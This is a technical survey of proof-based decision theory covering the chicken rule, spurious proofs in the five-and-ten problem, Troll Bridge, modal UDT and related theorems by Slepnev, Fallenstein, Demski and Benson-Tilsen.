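Slepnev's program doesn't specify the order in which the agent checks its actions. In 2013, a LessWrong user called Karl gave an example in which the order matters. Agents A and A′ are identical except that A checks D (defect) before C (cooperate), while A′ checks C before D. Each cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't cooperate with each other.

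In the models where the rule fires, the two agents always do opposite things:

| | A (checks D first) | A′ (checks C first) |
|---|---|---|
| □⊥ is true | D | C |
| □□⊥ is true, □⊥ is false | C | D |

S therefore can't prove that A and A′ act alike. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier twin dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). In the first row, A defects alone and gets 3, so 3 is the only payoff S could prove for A's defection. In the second row, A cooperates alone and gets 0, so 0 is the only payoff S could prove for A's cooperation. The same two payoffs apply to A′.

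If A found both payoffs, it would defect, since 3 is more than 0. But A′ wouldn't cooperate, because it either finds both payoffs and defects, or gives up. A then wouldn't get 3 by defecting, so S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, this can't happen, so A finds no complete set of payoffs and gives up. By the same argument, so does A′. If giving up means defecting, as it does for Nisan's agent, both get 1 when they could have had 2.

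The rule never fires in this game, but it still prevents cooperation because of what the agents would do if it fired. Karl considered this a serious problem for the whole approach. A comment in the same discussion explained why rearranging the agent doesn't obviously help. PA always has a model in which everything is provable, and PA can't prove anything that is false in that model, so the agent's choice will always depend on what happens there.

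### Why two copies cooperate

Nisan proved in 2012 that two copies of the same agent cooperate. The proof works because the copies act alike in the cases where A and A′ differ.

Nisan's players, A₀ and A₁, are the same formula with different indices. PA still has to prove that they act alike, because each looks for proofs about its own payoff. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Both players check defection (D) first.

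The proof has three cases. In the two where the rule applies, Nisan's lemma shows that the players act alike. In the third, no check succeeds for either player, and the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose A₀ cooperates. Then PA proves that C pays A₀ some amount a and D pays it some smaller amount b.
2. C can only pay 1 or −1, and D can only pay 0 or 2. If PA proved any other payoff for an action, it would refute that action, and a check would have succeeded. The only pair left with a > b is a = 1 and b = 0.
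3. C pays A₀ 1 only if A₁ cooperates too, and D pays it 0 only if A₁ also defects. PA therefore proves that the players act alike.
4. From this, PA also proves that C pays A₁ 1 and D pays it 0. A₁ finds the proof and cooperates.

Swapping the players shows that A₀ cooperates if A₁ does. The players therefore act alike in all three cases, and PA proves A₀ = A₁. It follows that PA proves a payoff of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, both players cooperate. (Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev remarked that this shouldn't be necessary, and Nisan later posted the version above.)

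If A₁ made its checks in a different order, the third case of this proof would still hold, but the first two would fail. PA could not then prove A₀ = A₁, even though those two cases never occur if PA is sound.

### An opponent that wants a proof

In a comment, Slepnev proposed another mismatch, but he withdrew the argument after an objection. He considered an agent A, which has the chicken rule, and a program B that cooperates if S proves A()=B() and otherwise defects. He expected A to give up and B to defect, because he thought S couldn't prove that A won't act on the rule and so couldn't prove that A and B act alike. Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that S can't prove A()=A(), which it obviously can.

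The conclusion was still correct, as a calculation new to this report shows. B has no chicken rule. In the models where □⊥ is true, S proves every statement, including A()=B(), so B cooperates. If A checks D first, it defects in those models, and the two actions differ.

If A checks C first, the players agree in those models, but they disagree in models where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. In these models, S proves □⊥ and derives from it that both players cooperate. B therefore finds its proof of A()=B() and cooperates, while A's second check makes A defect.

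S doesn't prove A()=B() with either order, so B defects. In both cases, A defects while B cooperates in one of the models. A gets 3 there, so 3 is the only payoff S could prove for A's defection. Cooperation pays at most 2, so A would defect if it found a proven payoff for each action. But B defects too, so A would get only 1, and S would have proved something false. A sound S can't do that, so A doesn't find both payoffs and gives up.

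The commenter had actually meant B to have the chicken rule too, and this changes the result. Suppose B makes the same checks as A in the same order before it looks for its proof. The players now act alike whenever the rule fires. If it doesn't fire and S proves A()=B(), then B cooperates, and A finds that cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 1, so A cooperates as well. This gives

S ⊢ □(A()=B()) → A()=B(),

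and by Löb's theorem S proves A()=B(). Both players cooperate. B gains nothing from the rule for its own protection, since it doesn't compare payoffs. It needs the rule only to match A in situations that never arise.

### A payoff that depends on provability

Fallenstein constructed a universe in which a single agent goes wrong, with no other player involved. Action a2 always pays 5. Action a1 pays 10, unless S proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0:

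```
def U():
    if A() == a2: return 5
    if S proves "A()≠a1": return 0
    return 10
```

If S is sound, it doesn't prove A()≠a1, so taking a1 would pay 10. But the agent takes a2.

To see why, let φ be the sentence "A()=a1 implies U()=0". S can prove □φ → φ:

1. Suppose S proves φ and the agent takes a1.
2. If the agent had reached the deliberation step, no check would have succeeded, so S would prove only one payoff for each action. These would be 0 for a1, because S proves φ, and 5 for a2, from the code of U. The agent would have taken a2.
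3. So the agent took a1 because of the chicken rule, which means that S proves A()≠a1.
4. By the code of U, a1 then pays 0, so φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, S proves φ. The rule doesn't fire, and the agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the five.

The chicken rule doesn't block the spurious proof of φ, because it blocks such proofs only when S can also prove the correct payoff. Here S can't prove that a1 yields 10, so a proof that it yields 0 doesn't contradict anything S can prove.

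The order of the checks doesn't matter in this universe. If the agent checks a1 second, the rule makes it take a1 only in models where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. S proves A()≠a1 in those models too, so a1 still yields 0 there.

Fallenstein proved the result for modal UDT, a version of the agent defined in provability logic. *Third-person counterfactuals* explains that this version has no explicit chicken rule, but Fallenstein notes that it implicitly does something very similar. A stronger proof system would help in this universe. If U depends on what PA proves, an agent that uses PA + Con(PA) and checks a1 first can prove that PA doesn't refute a1, so it takes a1 and gets 10. But one can write a matching universe for the stronger system, in which U depends on what PA + Con(PA) proves.

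We should expect some universe to defeat the agent, because we can write an "evil" universe for any agent. It runs a copy of the agent, punishes whoever acts like the copy and rewards whoever acts differently. The original agent always loses there, while a very simple program can win. Fallenstein doesn't think this counts against the agent, because the agent had no better option. If its program had returned the other action, the copy would have done the same, and the universe would still have punished the agent.

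An agent may also do badly because it can't work out what its actions lead to. Fallenstein gives the example of a universe that rewards a1 if PA is consistent and a2 if it isn't. Modal UDT with PA as its proof system proves no payoff for either action and falls back on a default, which may be the wrong one. But here the missing proofs at least indicate that something is wrong.

There is no such warning in the universe with payoffs 10, 5 and 0. S proves exactly one payoff for each action. Fallenstein calls this situation "fully informative", and in it modal UDT provably acts optimally by its own standard, under which taking the 5 is optimal. Someone who used S to check the choice afterwards would also conclude that it was optimal, because S proves that a1 would have had a payoff of 0.

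### Troll Bridge

The best-known example of this kind is the subject of Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the mathematical results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to get across a river. A troll lives under the bridge and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can also take a worse route through the stream, which below counts as staying off the bridge. In the basic version, the troll simply checks whether the agent's proof system is inconsistent:

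```
def U():
    if A() == stay: return 0
    if S proves "0=1": return -10
    return 10
```

If S is sound, crossing pays 10. Demski's agent looks for every provable implication from an action to a payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds. The proof that it stays off the bridge again goes through Löb's theorem. Let φ be "crossing pays −10", and reason in S:

1. Suppose S proves φ and the agent crosses.
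2. S also proves that staying pays 0, so the agent crosses only if S proves that crossing pays 10, or at least 0.
3. S has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. From this, S proves that crossing pays 10, because an implication with a false first half is true. But the agent crosses whenever S proves that crossing pays 10, and S can verify this from the code. So S proves that the agent crosses, and S is inconsistent.
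5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.

So S proves □φ → φ, and therefore φ. The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays off the bridge. Demski's version goes straight from step 3 to the inconsistency, and a commenter puzzled by the jump worked out step 4. For an agent with an explicit chicken rule that checks "cross" first, step 4 follows from Nisan's lemma, because refuting the first action on the list makes S inconsistent.

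Demski objects to the agent's certainty, not to its decision to avoid the bridge. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it makes sense for it to avoid a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. But the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has a proof that the bridge would blow up.

### Checking "stay" first

Stuart, a commenter on *Troll Bridge*, observed that the argument depends heavily on details of the agent's code. One such detail is the order of the checks. The calculation below, which is new to this report, shows that changing this order can reverse the result.

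Suppose the agent has an explicit chicken rule and checks "stay" before "cross". If S is inconsistent, the first check succeeds and the agent stays. S can verify this from the code:

S ⊢ □⊥ → A()=stay.

So S proves that if the agent crosses, S is consistent. In that case the troll does nothing and the agent gets 10, so S proves "A()=cross implies U()=10" directly from the code, without Löb's theorem. S also proves that the agent gets 0 if it stays. If S is sound, the rule doesn't fire, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

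The Löbian proof fails for this agent at the step that infers inconsistency from crossing. If the rule makes the agent cross, □□⊥ is true but □⊥ is false, so a troll that checks only for □⊥ does not destroy the bridge.

The agent's reasoning is still strange. Before, S proved that crossing would mean that S is inconsistent. With only the order of two lines of code changed, it now proves that crossing would mean that S is consistent, which happens to lead to the better action.

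Demski generally answers objections about the code by saying that the troll can be adapted to the agent. The troll is supposed to punish the agent for crossing for a dumb reason, and the chicken rule is a dumb reason to cross. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever S proves that the agent doesn't cross, the universe has the same form as Fallenstein's, with payoffs of 10, 0 and −10 in place of 10, 5 and 0. The agent then stays off the bridge whichever action it checks first. A troll that looks for □□⊥ has the same effect on the agent that checks "stay" first.

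A designer who knows which troll is under the bridge can therefore choose a safe order. But no order is safe against every troll, because for each action on the list, there are models in which the rule makes the agent take that action.

### An agent that weighs risks

A proof-based agent can't conclude that a bridge is probably safe. We might expect a probabilistic agent to cross if it is fairly confident in its own logic. If it is 99 per cent sure that S is consistent, crossing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

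In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent doesn't reason this way. The agent has a probability distribution P that gives probability 0 to any sentence its logic refutes. It chooses as follows:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if there is a tie.

The first two lines are a version of the chicken rule. They also ensure that the expected payoff of crossing is defined. That payoff is an average over the cases where the agent crosses, so it is undefined if those cases have probability 0. If the agent crosses because of line 1, the troll blows up the bridge.

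Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing has a payoff of −10, and the agent crosses. Line 3 can't have made it cross, since the expected payoff was −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Line 1 must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is indeed −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves that crossing has a payoff of −10. The agent is then certain of this and stays.

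Demski points out that the agent would stay however small the loss from the explosion, even 0.000001, so it can't be weighing a small risk against a large gain. The proof-based agent had an excuse for staying, but this agent seems to be making a plain mistake.

Two commenters thought that an agent with sensible uncertainty about its own logic would cross. Demski replied that if the Löbian argument goes through, even an uncertain agent becomes certain of the conclusion. The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, which is short. It doesn't need to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs from the start.

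Experience doesn't reliably help either. Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random to gather evidence. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. The troll blows up the bridge on the random crossings too, since the agent doesn't make them for a good reason. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but Demski states without giving the proof that it eventually finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing.

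### Faulty reasoning or an unfair test?

Demski and Eisenstat's example is meant to show that the agent has the wrong *counterfactuals*, meaning wrong answers to questions like "what would happen if I did this?" A deterministic program takes only one action, so the other actions are logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions about them "counterpossibles". A proof-based agent handles such a supposition by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. The examples above suggest that this method isn't always right.

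*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the mistake in one step of the argument. Its agent searches for a proof that a1 yields 10, takes a1 if it finds one, and otherwise takes a2. The proof that a1 yields 0 assumes that the agent takes a1 and infers that the search succeeded. This inference is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, because the search causes the action. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took a1 doesn't mean to change what led up to the action. In causal models, one evaluates an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects, but nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

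The same work rules out one way of repairing the counterfactuals. Scott Garrabrant had informally conjectured that a short proof of "if a, then u" indicates a genuine consequence when any proof of the opposite is much longer. If we limit the agent's search to proofs of up to length n, PA has a proof that a1 doesn't yield 10 whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that a1 yields 10 is longer than n, because the agent would otherwise have found it and taken a1. The conjecture would therefore wrongly count not getting 10 as a genuine consequence of taking a1.

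Demski compares the agent to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. The smoking lesion problem is a standard objection to that theory. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the agent on Troll Bridge avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic.

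One commenter defended the agent by restating its reasoning so that it sounds sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent, and the bridge would blow up. Demski accepted this as a fair summary and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological.

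Demski and the commenter then argued about a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the mate, so the sacrifice must be a mistake. Demski thought this was the same error as in Troll Bridge. The commenter replied that a player with real doubts about their own skill might be right to reason this way. Demski agreed for players who have some independent reason to think the move is bad, but the reasoning is still a mistake if the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after it.

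The proof-based agent arguably has an independent reason to avoid the bridge, because it never takes risks and can't prove that crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent is willing to take risks, so it has no such reason. It considers crossing bad because it has a proof that crossing is bad, and that proof works only because the agent would act on it.

Demski also reports another defence, in which supporters of proof-based decision theory say it is perfectly reasonable for the agent to think that its action can control whether PA is consistent. They conclude that the agent's reasoning isn't bad and that a problem that punishes it is unfair. Demski agrees that this is the main point in dispute. Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusions are right for an outside observer. An observer who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion,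 but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to cross.

A natural requirement for a fair test is that the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides or what one can prove about it. Fallenstein's universe seems to violate this, since a1 has a lower payoff if S proves that the agent doesn't take it. Fallenstein suspected that the universe fails a formal version of the requirement, but didn't try to prove it.

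The basic Troll Bridge meets the requirement. The troll checks whether S is consistent, which doesn't depend on the agent, and every program that crosses gets 10. We can also rewrite Fallenstein's universe to meet it. For an agent that checks a1 first, S proves that "S refutes a1" is equivalent to "S is inconsistent". We can therefore let a1 yield 10 if S is consistent and 0 if it isn't, which is the universe that *A Counterexample* uses. The agent still proves that a1 yields 0, so it takes the five, while any program that returns a1 gets 10.

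So the payoffs in these examples don't have to depend on the agent's reasoning. Someone does have to match the universe to the agent, by choosing the right proof system and, for an agent that checks its actions in a different order, the right number of boxes. Such universes are therefore rare, and Demski doesn't claim they are common. But an agent with a sound S should at worst be unsure about the payoffs in them, and instead it is certain of the wrong payoff.

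Demski later came to prefer counterfactuals that the agent learns from experience. After many safe crossings, such an agent would expect the next one to be safe, even if this conflicts with what its logic implies about crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski called the problem mostly settled but was less confident because the detailed theory was still missing.

The charge of unfairness is even weaker against Karl's example, because payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend only on the players' actions, and nobody has to choose them to suit a particular proof system. Cooperation can fail just because two programmers list the same two actions in a different order.

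## Can the rule be dropped?

If S is sound, the chicken rule never fires, yet it can stop two agents from cooperating just because they check their actions in different orders. Deleting the rule would be simpler, but the main argument against doing so is Benson-Tilsen's theorem about agents that have no chicken rule and know the order of their own search.

For each action in turn, the agent in the theorem goes through a list of possible payoffs, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action yields each one, and records the first payoff that the oracle confirms. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The universe is transparent, so PA can prove each action's true payoff. It is also *behavioural*, meaning that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff.

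For each action, such an agent keeps either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. As in Slepnev's second lemma, it can keep a wrong payoff only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves, for every payoff on the list, that the action yields it, so the first payoff the agent checks is provable and the agent keeps it.

In the five-and-ten universe, the theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tests for the ten is lower than 5 and also lower than the first payoff it tests for the five. (Ties go to the ten.) Here are some examples:

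| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
| 1 | 0 | the five |
| −1 | 0 | the ten |
| 5 | 7 | the ten |

In the second row, suppose PA proves A()≠10. The agent then keeps 0 as the payoff for the ten. It keeps either 5 or 1 for the five, and both are more than 0, so it takes the five. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □(A()≠10) → A()≠10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A()≠10. This derivation works with either payoff for the five, whereas the earlier one for the unprotected agent relied on the agent finding the right payoff.

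In the third row, the same argument applies to the five. PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and the agent takes the ten because of a spurious proof that the five yields −1. In the last row, even a spurious 7 is more than the other bill's 5.

Starting with 7 is safe only if no other action pays more than 7. Suppose the agent also has an action that pays 8, and starts with 9 when it asks about that action. The Löbian proof goes through again, and the agent passes up the ten for the 8. Benson-Tilsen concludes that only one kind of search guarantees the best action in every universe. For every action, the agent has to start with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. (There is a small exception. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the agent can safely start with 5 for the one action that wins all ties.)

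Starting with ∞ amounts to playing chicken. No action really yields ∞, so PA proves that an action yields ∞ only if it proves that the agent won't take that action. The agent would then value that action above everything else. If PA proved this of several actions, the agent would take the one its tie-breaking rule favors. Slepnev's agent does the same if it checks the actions in tie-breaking order, so an agent with n actions still needs n-fold iterated consistency.

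### Any agent that always chooses best

Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers only agents that stop at the first payoff they find for each action. A broader version covers any agent that learns about its universe only by asking which payoffs S proves for its actions, as long as it halts whatever the answers are. The argument is short when the agent has two actions.

In a transparent universe, the oracle says yes to exactly one payoff for an action that S doesn't refute, and to every payoff for one that S refutes. Suppose the agent takes a1 when S refutes both actions, and also when S refutes only a2. It then takes a1 whenever S refutes a2. S can verify this from the code:

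S ⊢ □(A()≠a2) → A()≠a2.

By Löb's theorem, S refutes a2, and the agent takes a1. The argument doesn't depend on the payoff of a2, so the agent takes a1 even if the payoff of a2 is a billion. To avoid this, it has to take a2 when S refutes only a2. Together with taking a1 when S refutes both, this gives the chicken rule with a1 checked first.

The argument assumes that a2 could have a higher payoff than a1. If a1 has the highest possible payoff, the agent loses nothing by ignoring a refutation of a2. The broader theorem excludes this case by allowing infinitely many payoffs with no highest one.

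### Would the agent keep the rule?

The rule works, but Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen is also unsure whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule.

Suppose a parent agent with the chicken rule chooses which program will play the five-and-ten game, and gets whatever that program gets. If the parent keeps the rule, the player is an agent that has the rule and checks the ten first. If the parent deletes the rule, the player is the agent from the first row of the table. All three programs use the same sound S.

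S proves that the player without the rule takes the five. The player with the rule takes the ten unless □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false, in which case its second check succeeds and it takes the five.

Suppose the parent checks "keep" before "delete". In the one bad case, the parent's second check also succeeds, so the parent deletes the rule. The player therefore takes the ten whenever the parent keeps the rule. S can prove this, so the parent compares 10 with 5 and keeps the rule.

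If the parent checks "delete" first, then in the bad case its second check makes it keep the rule, and it gets 5. S therefore can't prove that keeping the rule yields 10. If the parent breaks ties in favour of deleting, then by a Löbian argument S proves a payoff of 5 for keeping the rule as well, and the parent deletes it. If it breaks ties the other way, it finds no payoff for keeping the rule and gives up. So what an agent does with its own chicken rule can depend on the order in which it checks its actions.

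### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT has no line of code for the chicken rule. Its name comes from modal logic, the branch of logic that includes the laws of the box. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017) in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome and takes the action with the best outcome. Fallenstein's version makes the same choice with a search that starts from the best outcome:

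```
def A():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if S proves "A()=a implies the outcome is o": return a
    return a default action
```

In a comment, Slepnev noted that the chicken rule "is gone now" and said he could no longer remember why anyone had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent looks for only one payoff for each action. Once it finds a spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0, it never looks for a proof that taking the ten yields 10. Modal UDT looks for a proof of 10 before it looks for a proof of 0, so a spurious proof of the bad outcome does no harm if S also proves the good one.

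Demski pointed out that the method still contains a sort of chicken rule. If S refutes an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent wants to take it.

This implicit rule often needs a weaker consistency assumption than Slepnev's. Suppose the outcomes in the five-and-ten universe are 10, 5 and 0, and the agent asks about the ten first. S proves that the ten yields 10, so the agent takes it at once, even if S is inconsistent. If the agent asks about the five first, S must refute the five to prove that it yields 10. By the argument for a single check, S can do this only if it is inconsistent, so plain consistency is enough.

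In general, suppose the best outcome on the list is available and the k-th action is the first to yield it. The agent makes k − 1 implicit checks before it reaches that action, so it goes wrong exactly when □ₖ₋₁⊥ is true. The advantage disappears if the list starts with an outcome that no action yields, such as 20 dollars. The agent then asks about 20 dollars for every action before it asks about 10, and each question is a check of the chicken rule, so the agent needs n-fold consistency again.

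Fallenstein corrected Slepnev's claim that the approach makes spurious implications unprovable. If the agent asks about the ten first, S proves that it takes the ten, and so also proves that taking the five yields 10. This implication is spurious, but it does no harm because the agent has already chosen the better action. According to Fallenstein, either the agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious implications.

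### What a stronger system buys

Fallenstein also proved an optimality theorem for modal UDT. It applies to universes that we can write as formulas of modal logic and that are *provably extensional*, meaning PA proves that the outcome depends only on the agent's action. For every such universe, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT with PA + φ gets the best outcome any agent can get there.

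We can take φ to be a full list of what each action leads to. PA + φ then proves that the best action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops at this pair if it hasn't stopped already. If it stops earlier, PA + φ proves that some action leads to an outcome at least as good. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the agent gets that outcome.

φ contains the answer, which may seem like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens the requirement by showing that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival program if its proof system can prove what the rival does and gets. A comment on the post goes further by replacing the special axioms with a single series of systems. PA+1 is PA with the axiom Con(PA), PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n has the same theorems as PA with the axiom ¬□ₙ⊥, where the box means provability in PA.

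These axioms are enough because every modal formula without variables is equivalent to some combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. The axiom ¬□ₙ⊥ implies that the first n of these boxed sentences are false. For a large enough n, PA+n therefore decides every question about the universe that modal UDT needs answered. The same comment cites Fallenstein as saying that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

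For example, take the universe that rewards a1 if PA is consistent and a2 if it isn't. With PA+1, modal UDT proves that a1 leads to the best outcome and takes a1, so it no longer has to fall back on its default.

The right n depends on the universe, because for any fixed n, modal UDT with PA+n still loses in its own evil universe. The theorem also depends on soundness, since adding Con(S) to a system of finite height would only lower the height.

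Provable extensionality excludes many universes with a predictor, because the outcome there can depend on what is provable about the agent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which uses a stronger system in each successive search, so later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. But if the universe contains a predictor that uses PA+n, with n larger than the number of searches, the agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. In one such universe the agent gets a payoff of 5, while a program that always takes the other action gets 10.

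A commenter on that post suggested how much consistency the predictor's system would need for a single program to do well everywhere. Suppose there are N actions, and for each action there is a universe that rewards the agent only if PA+M proves that the agent takes that action. The commenter thought that one program can win in all N universes if and only if M is at least N − 1.

The case of two actions and M = 0 shows why. If PA is inconsistent, every search for a proof succeeds, so the program gets the same answers in both universes and takes the same action, say a1. One universe rewards a proof of A()=a2, but such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This obstacle doesn't arise if the predictor uses PA+1.

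### Agents that don't compare payoffs

An agent needs protection from spurious proofs only if it uses proofs to compare its actions. FairBot just cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so it does not need the chicken rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot, a program of this kind that searches for proofs up to a fixed length. If S is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it would first need a proof that the opponent cooperates, which is false.

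If the opponent is a program that halts, consistency is enough for this. When such an opponent defects, S can prove that it defects by simulating it, so a proof that it cooperates would make S inconsistent. Soundness also doesn't explain why DupocBot cooperates with its own copy, because in that case whether the hypothesis is true depends on whether the search succeeds. Löb's theorem explains this cooperation, as it does in Critch's work on FairBot.

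### The rule rediscovered

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) proposes the rule again, apparently independently of the earlier work. Its agent needs no oracle. For each action, it searches the proofs of PA in order of length until it finds one that gives the action's payoff. If it finds a refutation of the action first, it takes the action immediately.

The post assumes only that PA is consistent, which is enough because a fixed length limit makes the search finite. Any refutation of an action is therefore longer than the shortest proof of a payoff for it, so the agent can't reach a payoff by refuting the action and then deriving an arbitrary conclusion.

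That leaves a gap, which the post partly acknowledges. Suppose a spurious proof that the ten yields 0 is slightly shorter than the natural proof that it yields 10. Combining the two gives a refutation, but it is longer than either proof, so the agent stops searching before reaching it. The post suggests searching a little further, for example by another hundred symbols. Slepnev's agent without proof limits has a far larger margin.

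Nesov pointed out in a comment that the idea was already known as the chicken rule and had dealt with spurious proofs for the original agent in 2011. Nesov added that the modal logic formulation doesn't need the rule, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes the result work without an oracle. The post was kept for its presentation, with a note added about the earlier discovery.

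The post also includes a joke version of the rule for people: if they notice themselves concluding that they definitely wouldn't do something, they must do it immediately. It advises them to list the acceptable options first.

Another post, *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, dismisses the rule as a hack that leaves the real problem of counterfactuals unsolved. It describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. We can prove from brain scans that the agent will picture only 5, and we can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Choosing 10 then leads to a contradiction, so we can prove that choosing 10 yields any payoff. The post claims that the rule can't prevent this, because nobody has proved anything about the choice itself. It makes the same argument with a predictor in place of the mental image.

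This objection fails if the agent has an oracle. Anyone who can prove both statements can also prove that the agent doesn't choose 10, which is what the rule checks for. The objection has some force against an agent with a limit on proof length, because the proof about the choice may be slightly too long for the agent to find. But the criticism that the rule doesn't say how to construct counterfactuals is still valid, and Fallenstein's universe and Troll Bridge support it.

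### Probabilities in place of proofs

For an agent that uses probabilities, an action with probability 0 is the counterpart of a refuted action. Demski remarked in the comments on cousin_it's post that taking any such action prevents division by 0 in evidential decision theory.

A probabilistic version of the rule needs a distribution that never gives probability 0 to an action the agent takes, whereas the original needs a consistent S. This is hard to combine with full self-knowledge. Suppose an agent takes an action exactly when the action has probability 0, and the distribution gives probability 1 to this fact and to every true statement about its own values. If the distribution gives the action probability 0, it must also give it probability 1. Paul Christiano and colleagues avoid such paradoxes by using distributions that describe their own values only approximately. Benson-Tilsen suspects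 that in this framework the rule may only guarantee an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. The agent can divide by such a number, but an equally small error in its beliefs can then change the result completely.

A more common remedy is random exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random a small fraction of the time, so every action has a positive probability. This doesn't require a consistent proof system, but the random choices must be good evidence about deliberate ones, and on Troll Bridge they aren't.

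Exploration also makes the agent actually take bad actions, which the chicken rule does not do when S is sound. Suppose one action has a utility of 10 and the other has a utility of minus a million. An agent that explores 1 per cent of the time, and then picks either action with equal probability, takes the disastrous one once in 200 decisions on average, and so loses an average of 5,000 per decision.

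Jessica Taylor's proposal in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* keeps the benefit of exploration without the random choices. It relies on the mistake in the five-and-ten universe being unstable. An agent that is certain to take the five can believe anything about the payoff from taking the ten. But if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the ten, its average payoff when it does so is exactly 10, so it should prefer the ten.

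Taylor's agent consults a *conditional oracle*, which compares the agent's chances of success given each action. The right answers depend on what the agent does, which in turn depends on the oracle's answers. The oracle's answers may be random, so Taylor looks for a probability distribution over possible oracles that answers correctly about itself. This alone doesn't exclude the mistake, because any answer about an event of probability 0 counts as correct. Taylor therefore also requires the distribution to be a limit, or an average of limits, of answers that are correct about nearby distributions in which every possible oracle has a positive probability.

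In those nearby distributions the agent takes the ten with positive probability, so the only correct answer is that the ten is better. The same answer holds in the limit, and the agent takes the ten with certainty.

Here the counterpart of consistency is the existence of such a distribution. Taylor doesn't have to assume it, because a fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists for any finite set of programs that always halt. But like modal UDT, Taylor's agent still evaluates the five by looking at cases that never occur. Modal UDT looks at models in which PA is inconsistent, and Taylor's agent looks at nearby distributions in which the oracle is slightly wrong about itself.

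With more than two actions, Taylor splits the choice between several agents. Each either takes one particular action or passes control to the next. If an agent expects the next one to choose badly, it may never pass control, and the next one then has no reason to choose well. Taylor first argued that the nearby distributions rule this out, but later added a correction saying that it sometimes happens.
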